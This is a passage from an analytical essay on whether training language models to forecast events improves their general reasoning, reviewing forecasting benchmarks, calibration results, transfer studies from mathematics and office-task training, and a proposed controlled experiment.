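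Levy changed the model, the reward, the questions and the tools, and kept improving the tools and training data along the way, so this was not a controlled comparison. The curve also gets steeper partly because he plots performance against cost and found ways to save money. Access to search is not enough either. In his thesis, models of up to 14 billion parameters that could read old Wikipedia pages and were trained on real outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question, though those runs also used the version of GRPO that distorts probabilities.

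Levy's emphasis on information is compatible with the finding by Ye and colleagues that better search produced only a fifth of the gain. In their table, having articles at all improved the untrained model's score by 0.099, more than any effect of training in that test. But the untrained model could already find most of the useful articles, so training it to search better added only 0.016. A model limited to thin summaries will benefit greatly from being able to search, even if it never gets better at searching.

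### New skill or existing ability?

Training might teach a model something new, or it might draw out an ability the model already had but seldom used, which researchers call elicitation. The difference matters for the worry because other training or a well-designed prompt might also bring out an ability the model already has.

The small training sets suggest that training elicits abilities the model already had. A yes/no outcome carries at most one bit of information, so the 2,113 outcomes Afifi and colleagues used carry at most 264 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. That is far too little to teach the model many facts about the world, but it can train the model to use the better of its existing methods consistently. The model could have learned a little more from the articles it read, since training reinforces what it wrote about them.

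Untrained models also forecast better with a better harness, the software that runs a model's searches and manages its notes. Ye and colleagues gave the untrained GLM-4.5-Air a harness designed by Kevin Murphy, which makes the model keep an explicit record of its probabilities and evidence, and averages four forecasts. The model's Brier score on the Polymarket events improved from 0.731 to 0.671, more than half of the gain from training. On FutureX it improved only from 0.612 to 0.592, about a quarter of the gain from training.

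The rubric experiment by Chai and colleagues is the most striking case, because their model improved without learning how any event turned out. On the 126 Polymarket questions, the untrained model scored 0.221 with an ordinary harness and 0.193 with theirs. Fine-tuning on examples of the working method brought the score to 0.162, and reinforcement learning on the judge's grades brought it to 0.147. GLM-5.2, which did the grading, scored only 0.174 with an ordinary harness, so the trained model did not simply copy the judge's forecasting skill. Reinforcement learning improved the probabilities but not the choice of outcome, as the share of correct calls went from 77.8% to 77.0%. The model seems to have learned to work carefully and state sensible probabilities, but with only 126 questions from a single week, luck could have played a large part.

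Other results are harder to explain as elicitation alone. Chandak and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on increasingly large subsets of their questions, and its accuracy and Brier score kept improving up to the full set of about 52,000, which raised accuracy by 25 percentage points. If training only unlocked an existing ability, the gains would probably have leveled off much earlier. But this model had received no reinforcement learning before, so it may have been learning the basic skill of reasoning through a question, which many newer models already have.

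Ye and colleagues found that a model forecasts better if it practices forecasting each event on several dates instead of one. Of two models trained on the same 1,028 events, the one that used a single date per event scored 0.668 and the one that used several scored 0.626 (lower is better). The difference was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and only 0.017 for those made within three days of the end. Since the extra dates added no new outcomes, the model must have learned from judging the same event with different amounts of evidence. It may have gained a new skill or become more reliable at one it already had.

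Mantic's trained model also makes different mistakes than the leading commercial models. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. This doesn't necessarily mean that training gave the model a new skill. The model was already different from the others before training, which may only have made it accurate enough to be worth including.

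The two explanations overlap in practice. If a model reads the rules of a question carefully in one attempt out of sixteen, and training makes it do so every time, then training has made an existing ability reliable. For someone who depends on the model's forecasts, that reliability may matter more than whether the ability is new.

### Low costs and old rivals

Training a model to forecast can take little compute. Levy trained his smaller models in two to three hours on a single H100, a processor commonly used for AI. Chandak and colleagues used about 1,000 H100-hours for their final model and about 20,000 including all their experiments. They also spent about $3,000 to write the training and test questions. Letting a model search during training takes more compute because each attempt becomes much longer. The main run by Ye and colleagues took 62 hours on 136 processors, or about 8,400 processor-hours,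 for only 1,028 events.

Levy argues that AI companies can't be doing much of this training yet. By his account, a few thousand dollars of it improved a model's forecasts more than general progress did in the two years from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro. His test had only 100 questions, so the exact comparison is uncertain. He acknowledges that the best AI forecasting systems still beat his model. Those systems seem to use elaborate research software and combine several models' forecasts.

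The commercial models in these comparisons were often no longer the newest, partly because backtesting needs models with older knowledge cutoffs. Afifi and colleagues published in October 2026 but compared their model with Claude Opus 4.5, which was older than Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February. The trained models also had the advantage of having practised with the same tools and limits used in the test. Chai and colleagues gave their own model a better harness than they gave its rivals.

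None of these studies trained one of the leading commercial models, so the gain for such a model is unknown. It may well be smaller, because much of the measured improvement came from correcting overconfidence and unreliable answers, and a stronger model has fewer of these faults. One candidate for Mantic's next experiment is Kimi K2.5, which forecasts better than gpt-oss-120b before any training.

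## Is forecasting skill separate from general capability?

Language models that do well on general tests also tend to forecast well. This correlation is consistent with the second premise of the worry, that training on events improves a model's general grasp of the world, but it would also appear if general ability improved forecasting and training on events did not improve general ability. A model that reads carefully and knows a lot of history will forecast elections better even if its developer never rewarded it for forecasting.

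If a developer can greatly improve a model's forecasts while its other abilities stay the same, a high forecasting score is poor evidence that the model is more capable in general.

### What the main benchmarks test

ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) consists entirely of questions that nobody can answer yet, so no model can have seen the outcomes. The organisers release a new set every two weeks. Half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other half are "dataset" questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from databases. An example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% in a month. Each dataset question has up to eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years away. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, scores currently run from 0 to 100, where an uninformed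 guess scores 50, and are adjusted for question difficulty.

FutureX sets new questions every week for AI agents that search the live web. According to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), the questions range from multiple choice with few options to open-ended ones about things that change quickly, and the hardest level counts for 40% of the total.

Prophet Arena takes its events from active prediction markets. Every model receives the same prepared information about an event and forecasts the outcome at several dates before the event resolves (*LLM-as-a-Prophet*, 2025). This makes the models easy to compare, but it leaves out the search for evidence, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) calls arguably the most critical part of forecasting.

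Metaculus tests models and complete systems separately. Its *FutureEval* describes a leaderboard on which every model gets the same prompt, and tournaments in which developers enter bots built however they like. A typical question is how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A hand-picked group of people, the Pro Forecasters, also answers some of the questions.

*FutureSim* tests whether an agent revises its forecasts sensibly as news arrives. For each question, the agent lists possible outcomes with their probabilities and updates the list as the program replays the news. *FutureSim* reports that leading agents make these updates suboptimally, though better tools might raise their scores. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that most replays, unlike live tests, confine the agent to a frozen copy of the web.

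### Where the best systems stand

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions about the coming weeks and months. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from the startup Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for the others). Finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than showing that they are equal.

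In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports that in early autumn superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, the general public 62.8 and ordinary language models just over 61. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened, so even the leaders are far from perfect foresight.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions from the ones the AI systems answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts that are two years old. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

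Another problem with the market questions is that a respectable score may show little more than an ability to read a price, because forecasters can see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), calculates that anyone who just submitted this price would have scored 70.9 on market questions in August. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none beat it by enough to rule out luck across so many tests. The organisers' own test models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% to everything, and 68.1 with it.

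The Metaculus comparison is more direct because the Pros and the bots answer the same questions at the same time, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The Pros had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual Pros still took the top four places in the summer, and six of the top ten.

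Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with about fifty questions. One placed third in the spring edition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer edition, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that competes in the Cup. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on the final ranking.

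The top forecasting systems are mostly specialised software built around general models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind them.

### How closely forecasts follow general progress

Karger and colleagues compared the Brier scores of the 17 models in their first test, in 2024, with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They also compared the scores with estimates of the computing power used to train the models. The table also includes two estimates of progress over time, one from the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and the other from *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses.

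| General measure | Relation to forecasting | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena rating | correlation of −0.68 with Brier score | 2024 |
| Training compute (logarithm) | correlation of −0.67 with Brier score | 2024 |
| Release date | leading Brier score fell from 0.117 to 0.102 | October 2024 to October 2025 |
| Release date | Metaculus score rose by about 0.9 points a month | estimate from May 2026 |

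The correlations are negative because a lower Brier score is better. With 17 models, a measured correlation of −0.68 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to −0.9. The correlation with compute is less certain, with a p-value of 0.046. Karger and colleagues extended the compute trend to estimate how much compute a model would need to match superforecasters, and the upper end of their range was about 900 times the lower end. Most of the best scores also came from models that were given the market price in their prompt, so some of the correlation may reflect how sensibly a model uses that price.

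None of the 17 models had any extra training for the test. Their forecasts presumably improved as a by-product of general training, so the correlation can't show what forecasting training does. Even a strong correlation between forecasting and mathematics would be little evidence that one skill improves the other, because both could improve with compute. For example, if forecasting scores have a correlation of 0.67 with compute, mathematics scores have one of 0.9, and compute is the only link between them, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.60 with each other.

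General ability plausibly helps with forecasting. De Neufville writes that Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He says a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. In 2025 he doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind, partly because they had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics.

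Forecasting skill is only loosely related to general capability. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared 65 bots that used the same prompt with different models or settings. GPT-5.1 came first, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2, and o3, a much older OpenAI model, came fourth, almost level with GPT-5.2. The margins of error overlap, so some of this ranking is probably luck. The bot team's results against the Pros didn't closely follow the release of better models either. They showed no improvement over the four tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and then the gap almost closed by spring 2026. The early results were so noisy that they could have hidden a steady improvement.

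Forecasting skill could also stop rising with general ability once models forecast about as well as trained people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predict that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. If they are right, forecasting scores will level off about where they are now while models keep improving at other things. The results so far fit this prediction, but they also fit a steady rise that has only just reached the human level.

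A good record on ordinary questions also doesn't guarantee accuracy on unusual ones. Alexander notes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months.

### What raises scores without a more capable model

The most direct evidence that forecasting is a separate skill comes from small models that match much larger ones at it, such as the one Chandak and colleagues trained. Companies make stronger claims about their own products. Lightning Rod Labs announced in April 2026 that its small model Foresight V3 ranked first on Prophet Arena, ahead of every frontier model. In July, its *AI reaches human superforecaster range* described a model that runs on a single GPU as performing strongly alongside much bigger ones.

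*AI forecasting in 2026* partly supports the view that forecasting skill is separate from general capability. It reports that an earlier 32-billion-parameter version of Foresight reached first place in Prophet Arena's sports category, on live questions. But it also finds that none of the small fine-tuned models in published papers had matched the best frontier models of their time, and that some of the evidence came from private backtests. Prophet Arena may also suit small models unusually well because it supplies the research to every model, so a well-calibrated small model has less of a disadvantage there than in a tournament where it has to find the evidence itself.

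Levy claims that a few thousand dollars of training improved a model's forecasting more than two years of general AI progress did. This points the same way, though his test was small. AI companies spent many orders of magnitude more over those two years, but Levy started from DeepSeek V3.1, which had already received very expensive general training. His result suggests that this training had left a lot of forecasting ability unused, but a weak model might not have improved as much for the same money. *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* adds that the trained model did even better with simple live tools than with the archive tools from its training, so part of its score depended on what it could look up.

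Forecasting scores can improve without any change to the model. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an analysis in which Metaculus recalibrated bots' forecasts from two tournaments, a simple control that the training studies lacked. This improved the Brier score on yes/no questions by 0.016. The Forecasting Research Institute reports an improvement of 0.015 for a year of progress in language models. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but recalibration seems to help about as much as a year of general progress, even though it adds no knowledge or reasoning.

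Search and ensembling (combining several forecasts) help too. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters it, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. Mantic's system used models with no forecasting training and beat the Metaculus community's combined forecast in the autumn 2025 Cup. In that season's bot tournament, the five best systems scored 5 to 11 more points per question than a simple bot using the same kind of model. General progress adds about 0.9 points a month, so this lead equals roughly 6 to 12 months of progress. Metaculus estimates about nine months.

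The underlying model still matters a lot. In the first year of the Metaculus tournaments, simple bots with a new model and a single prompt often beat elaborate systems. One that used OpenAI's o1 won in early 2025, and one that used o3 came second a few months later. Metaculus found that better prompts alone could not make an older model forecast as well as a frontier one. Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concludes that the surrounding software mattered much more once almost everyone was using a frontier model. Spring 2026 was the first tournament in which none of Metaculus's own simple bots reached the top ten.

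Forecasting skill therefore looks partly separate from general capability. General ability accounts for much of the difference between an old model and a new one, but a developer can add the equivalent of perhaps another year of model progress through calibration, research and averaging. Forecasting training could raise a model's score through those gains alone. The second premise requires it to improve general ability too, and a forecasting benchmark can't show whether it does.

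### Do benchmarks steer developers towards forecasting?

The people who run forecasting benchmarks often want them to guide development as well as measure it. Karger and colleagues publish forecasts and written reasoning from people and models, and suggest that researchers use them to fine-tune models to reason better in changing real-world conditions. *FutureSim* ends with the hope that it will guide AI progress towards agents that keep learning and adapting. *FutureWorld* goes further and turns a live benchmark into a training environment.

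Developers can also win prizes and publicity. Metaculus offers $175,000 a year, and its MiniBench tournament runs every two weeks so that developers get results quickly. Of the bot makers Metaculus surveyed, 54% found MiniBench useful for improving their systems. Levy used resolved MiniBench questions as training data. The organisers of the 2026 forecasting workshop at ICML ran a hackathon beforehand, in which teams competed on the Prophet Arena leaderboard for invitations to present at the workshop.

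So far, most of this effort seems to have gone into the software around the models, which improves forecasts without giving the next general model any new ability. The entries from xAI and Google DeepMind are more relevant to the worry, because those companies could add forecasting to the training of their main models. But ForecastBench allows search tools, fine-tuning and ensembles, so readers can't tell from its leaderboard whether a company has done so.

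The scoring also affects what developers work on. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* argues that dataset questions favour AI because they depend on long historical records and quick feedback. On market questions, Dominus found one anonymous entry with 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price. The entry may have copied the price or reached a similar number independently. About half of the market questions also have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves a forecaster little to add. A developer can raise a model's score a lot by looking up prices and historical rates, but neither is likely to make the model better at anything else. Dominus suggests that the organisers show on the leaderboard the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price.

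## Does forecasting training improve other kinds of reasoning?

Very few researchers have tested whether forecasting training improves a model's performance on other tasks. The clearest finding is that a model trained to forecast news events also states its confidence more accurately on questions about science and obscure facts. But a model can do this without reasoning any better, and training with a similar reward on questions unrelated to events has the same kind of effect.

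### Better confidence on science and trivia questions

Chandak and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter forecaster on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. The model had no articles to consult. They report that its calibration improved on all three benchmarks, although the training questions were all about events.

Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 obscure questions right and states 90% confidence in every answer. Its Brier score is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. If it learns to state 10% confidence in every answer, its score improves to 0.09 and its calibration becomes perfect, but it still gets the same 10 questions right. Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know". In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they described the result on SimpleQA as a reduction in hallucinations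 (false statements that a model presents as fact). An institution would value this reduction, but the rule only removes wrong answers without adding right ones.

Higher accuracy would be better evidence of improved reasoning than better calibration. Chandak and colleagues chart changes in accuracy on general benchmarks in an appendix, but they don't discuss them in their main results. The only improvement they claim outside forecasting is in calibration, both in those results and in *Curating the Future*, the ICML 2026 version of the paper.

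Even a large gain in SimpleQA accuracy after forecasting training would be hard to interpret, because the model might just have become better at recalling facts it learned in pretraining. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on plain factual questions raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points in models of several sizes, and that the gains carried over to other sets of factual questions, including SimpleQA.

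A model's stated confidence can also fail to reflect information the model contains. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes fitting probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for forecasting. The probes produced much better calibrated probabilities than the model stated. Some of the information needed for good calibration was therefore already inside the model, and training that improves calibration may partly teach the model to report it.

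The consistency checks that Chandak and colleagues ran on forecasts up to 2028 are closer to a test of reasoning. They cover ten rules of logic, such as the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A alone. One of the two measures, arbitrage, is the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model's inconsistent probabilities.

| Rule | Arbitrage measure before training | After training | Change |
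|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequences of an event | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| The same question reworded | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| An event and its opposite | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| Average of all ten rules | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

On the second measure, based on a statistical test, the average improved by only 4%. These detailed results don't support the 44% and 19% improvements in the paper's main text. After training, the model was also worse at one of the simplest rules, the one about an event and its opposite. If training had improved the model's general understanding of probability, one would expect it to do better on this rule too.

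### The same reward without any events

The better calibration on science and trivia might come from the scoring rule and have little to do with predicting events. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a similar scoring approach on ordinary questions. Their reward, which Chandak and colleagues call Brier-only, combines correctness with a Brier score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. In a separate experiment, they used 15,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection.

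For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the model with a reward for correct answers only. They then tested every version on kinds of questions it had not been trained on, including trivia, common sense and science. They also tested the HotpotQA models on two sets of mathematics questions.

| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy on the trained kind | Accuracy on other kinds | Calibration error on other kinds |
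|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | untrained | 39.7% | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | correctness | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | untrained | 56.1% | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Big-Math | correctness | 72.9% | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Big-Math | correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Training with the Brier term cut calibration error on unfamiliar kinds of question by almost half, although the model had never forecast an event, while training with the correctness reward alone increased the error. The scoring rule can therefore produce the kind of transfer that Chandak and colleagues found. Events may also contribute, but nobody has compared training the same model on event questions with training it on other questions.

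Training with the Brier term not only lowered the HotpotQA model's confidence overall but also made it somewhat better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, which is more useful than lower confidence alone. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 54% before training, barely better than a coin flip, to 68% after.

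Damani and colleagues also asked this model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, its calibration error on other questions rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its error only from 0.46 to 0.39. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, not the instruction to think about uncertainty.

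There is less evidence that gains in accuracy carried over to other questions. The HotpotQA model with the Brier term gained 22.4 percentage points on HotpotQA and 2.9 on other questions. Damani and colleagues write in the paper's text that training on HotpotQA did not improve accuracy elsewhere, but in a figure caption they count the 2.9 points as an improvement. After training on mathematics, the model with the plain correctness reward gained more on other questions than the one with the Brier term, so the Brier term has no consistent advantage in accuracy.

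Calibration and ability need separate measurements because a model can get better at judging its answers while getting more of them wrong. This happened with one version of the mathematics model, which Damani and colleagues trained to imitate another model's analyses of uncertainty on 500 examples before reinforcement learning. On other questions, it had the lowest calibration error, 0.18, but its accuracy was 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

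### Transfer between kinds of forecast

Forecasting skill doesn't always carry over from one type of forecasting question to another. Chandak and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 questions each, one on open-ended questions written from *Forbes* articles, one on yes/no questions from Manifold, and one on an equal mixture. Open-ended training alone did not improve the model's yes/no forecasts on Metaculus. On open-ended validation questions, the model's score improved by 0.095 with open-ended training, 0.074 with the mixture, and only 0.013 with yes/no training.

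The comparison is somewhat biased against yes/no questions. The Manifold set went back five years, so the model may already have known many of the outcomes.

The gap also seems easy to close. The final training run included only 2,000 yes/no questions, less than 4% of the total, but they were enough for good performance on that format. Chandak and colleagues put them in separate batches at the end, because random mixing would have left fewer than ten in each batch of 256. They call the separation crucial. If the model needed so little practice, it probably already understood the events and only had to learn a different way of answering. This weakens the case against transfer, but it also suggests that much of what a model learns in forecasting training is tied to the answer format.

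The calibration result may fit this pattern, and format may matter more than subject. SimpleQA questions, like the news questions, have short open-ended answers, so the model could use the same approach of giving an answer and judging how likely it is to be right.

The source of the reward can also limit transfer. Levy's models trained on market prices did poorly on other kinds of question. In *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, he reports that the last two versions of his later model did best on the spring 2026 Metaculus questions. He trained them on a wide variety of questions, including personal ones such as "If I do X, will I regret it?" The variety may have helped, but these versions also had the most training, and his results can't separate the two effects.

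### When training on mathematics helps elsewhere

There is much more evidence about training on mathematics than about training on forecasting. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) evaluated more than 20 models and found that most of those that excelled at mathematics had improved little at other tasks. The study then trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. Training them to imitate worked solutions often damaged their other abilities, while reinforcement learning improved their performance on other reasoning tasks and on some tasks that require little reasoning. Forecasting training also uses reinforcement learning, so this is weak evidence that its benefits may transfer too.

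Other experiments found less improvement outside the subject being trained. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics helped with other mathematics tests but left performance on coding and science almost unchanged, whatever the size of the model. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on code improved most other abilities of a model that had already learned to follow instructions, but made a base model, which had only been pretrained, worse at most of them. Part of the decline occurred because the base model had picked up the rigid format of coding answers, so the grading program often couldn't find its answers to other questions.

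In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for the same number of steps. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base, before and after | Gemma-3-12B-IT, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
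| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Both models improved at mathematics, but their scores on programming, science, planning and tool use moved in opposite directions. Some of these changes may be noise, since 2.2 points on GPQA-Diamond is only about four of its 198 questions. Gemma had also already been trained to follow instructions, unlike Qwen3-14B-Base, and it gained so little at mathematics that it had less improvement to carry over to other subjects. Even so, a result from one model is a poor guide to another. Chandak and colleagues tested transfer to other benchmarks mainly with a model from the Qwen family, which gained more here.

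Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen trained on 48,000 mathematics problems with Qwen trained for the same number of steps on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. With the coding problems, it scored 46.2% instead of 33.1% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 72.1% instead of 66.1% on planning. This shows that training on one subject can sometimes improve performance in a second subject more than extra practice in the second would, although coding is much closer to mathematics than forecasting is.

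Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simple mathematical model, in which a language model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning favours the strategies that worked in training. In the limit of long training, the favoured strategies keep their relative frequencies and all others disappear. The chance of picking a workable strategy for a new problem is then

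P(favoured and workable) / P(favoured)

where both probabilities are those of the untrained model. Suppose it uses algebra for 50% of its attempts at some problem, trial and error for 30% and a diagram for 20%, and training favours the first two. If only trial and error works, the chance of picking it rises from 30% to 30/80, or 37.5%. If only a diagram works, the chance falls from 20% to zero.

To look for this effect in practice, Cheng and colleagues compared 16 attempts at each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that was absent from the untrained model's attempts at the same question. The untrained model may already have used these strategies occasionally, since a strategy it uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

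Forecasting training presumably favours strategies such as starting from a historical rate, comparing sources and keeping confidence moderate. If so, it should help with other problems that need these strategies, such as medical diagnosis or investment decisions. Historical rates don't help prove theorems, so the training might not improve a model's mathematical proofs, and might even make the model slightly worse at them. Nobody has tested either prediction.

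### Learning how to finish a task

A model can also learn ways of working that apply to many subjects. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks covering spreadsheets, documents, scheduling and web research. A typical task of this kind is to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which to renew. A program grades the finished work against several criteria. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score rose by 5.8 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of work on real software projects.

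Ritchie and colleagues found that after training, the model reread less of the code, wrote shorter changes that were closer to the reference solution, and was almost twice as likely to run a formal test. They conclude that it had become better at setting intermediate goals, keeping track of what it had learned, remembering the original request and checking its work. The experiment doesn't isolate which feature of the office tasks caused the improvement, and they present the role of long, complicated tasks as a hypothesis. They also work for Surge AI, which sells training data and would benefit if such tasks proved valuable.

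*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. After training on 1,700 long coding tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code improved on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The study attributes the gains to the model learning "a way of finishing work", because it already had most of the knowledge it needed. The 20-point gain amounts to only four more tasks solved, from one to five, on a 20-task test.

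If these explanations are right, how well forecasting skills transfer to other tasks should depend on how the model practises forecasting. Chandak and colleagues supply the articles in advance, so their model gets no practice at managing a long task. A forecaster that does its own research has to decide what to look up, keep track of evidence and revise its view, which could help it with other research. But it gets less practice at checking its work, one of the habits that improved most in the office study, than a programmer who can run a test before submitting an answer. A forecaster has to submit its answer before anyone can know whether it is right.

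Any such gain would come from doing long tasks. Developers can already get it by training models on office work or coding, so it would not support the claim that predicting events teaches a model something special.

### The missing experiment

Apart from the general benchmarks in Chandak and colleagues' appendix, no published study seems to have trained a model to forecast events and then tested it on mathematics, coding or agent tasks. Testing whether forecasting training improves other reasoning requires comparing copies of the same model that get equal amounts of different training. Before-and-after scores are not enough, because reinforcement learning on almost anything can change a model's answers in general ways, such as making them easier for a program to read.

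*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) offers a partial template for testing whether forecasting training improves other kinds of reasoning. It added training on games to training on mathematics and tested the results on seven general benchmarks and two sets of interactive tasks. Mathematics accounted for most of the improvement on the general benchmarks, and the games raised the average slightly further. The best version scored 1.43 points higher on average than the one labelled Math+GRPO, but lower on MMLU-Pro. Repeating the experiment with forecasting questions instead of games would give a first answer for forecasting.

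A fuller experiment would train five copies of the same model, each with the same computing power.

| Further training | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Forecasting questions about events after the knowledge cutoff | The effect of forecasting training |
| Questions in the same style, with the same reward, about events before the cutoff | Whether prediction matters, or only the subject and the scoring rule |
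| Forecasting questions, rewarded only for a readable answer | How much comes from learning the format |
| Mathematics and code | How forecasting compares with existing training |
| Half forecasting, half mathematics and code | Whether forecasting adds anything to existing training |

The second copy is the most important control. Its questions, such as "Who became prime minister of Ukraine in March 2020?", have the same form as the question about July 2025, but a model can answer them from memory. If both copies improve equally at science or coding, having to predict the answer contributed nothing. The third copy is a useful precaution because in Levy's experiment with school mathematics, a reward for format alone did slightly better than a noisy reward based on outcomes.

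An experiment to test this should use a model that has already had the extensive training in mathematics and code that leading models now get, because gains in weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones. When Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning on ordinary text, their 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, but their 8-billion-parameter model gained only 2.0. The experiment should also include at least two model families, since Qwen and Gemma responded so differently to training on mathematics, and researchers should report accuracy separately from calibration.

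Detecting a small gain would require a large test. Suppose that, of two copies of a model, the one trained on forecasting is two points more accurate, and that on 20% of the questions one copy is right and the other wrong. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the standard error of the difference is √(0.20/198), or about 3.2 points, so the gain would be too small to distinguish from noise. On the roughly 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so the gain would be clear. Agent benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of tasks, so researchers could detect only large effects unless they combined several benchmarks.

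These experiments are feasible. Testing five kinds of training on two model families, with three repetitions of each combination, would take 30 runs. Chandak and colleagues needed 1,000 H100-hours for their final model. If each run needed the same amount, the total would be 30,000 H100-hours, one and a half times what they used for their whole project. Longer tasks or larger models would require more compute.

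If the forecasting copy beat the copy trained on old events at mathematics, coding or agent tasks, that would be the first direct support for the second premise. To support the fourth premise, the mixture would have to beat the copy trained only on mathematics and code, because a developer who already trains on mathematics and code would gain general ability from forecasting only if it were a better use of the same computing power.

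## Does learning to predict events build a model of the world?

A forecaster can do well on ordinary questions without understanding much, by knowing how often each kind of event happens or by repeating what better-informed people expect. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) states the opposite view, that people who forecast well "must have some accurate mental model of the world". The second premise of the worry holds only if something like this view is true of language models.

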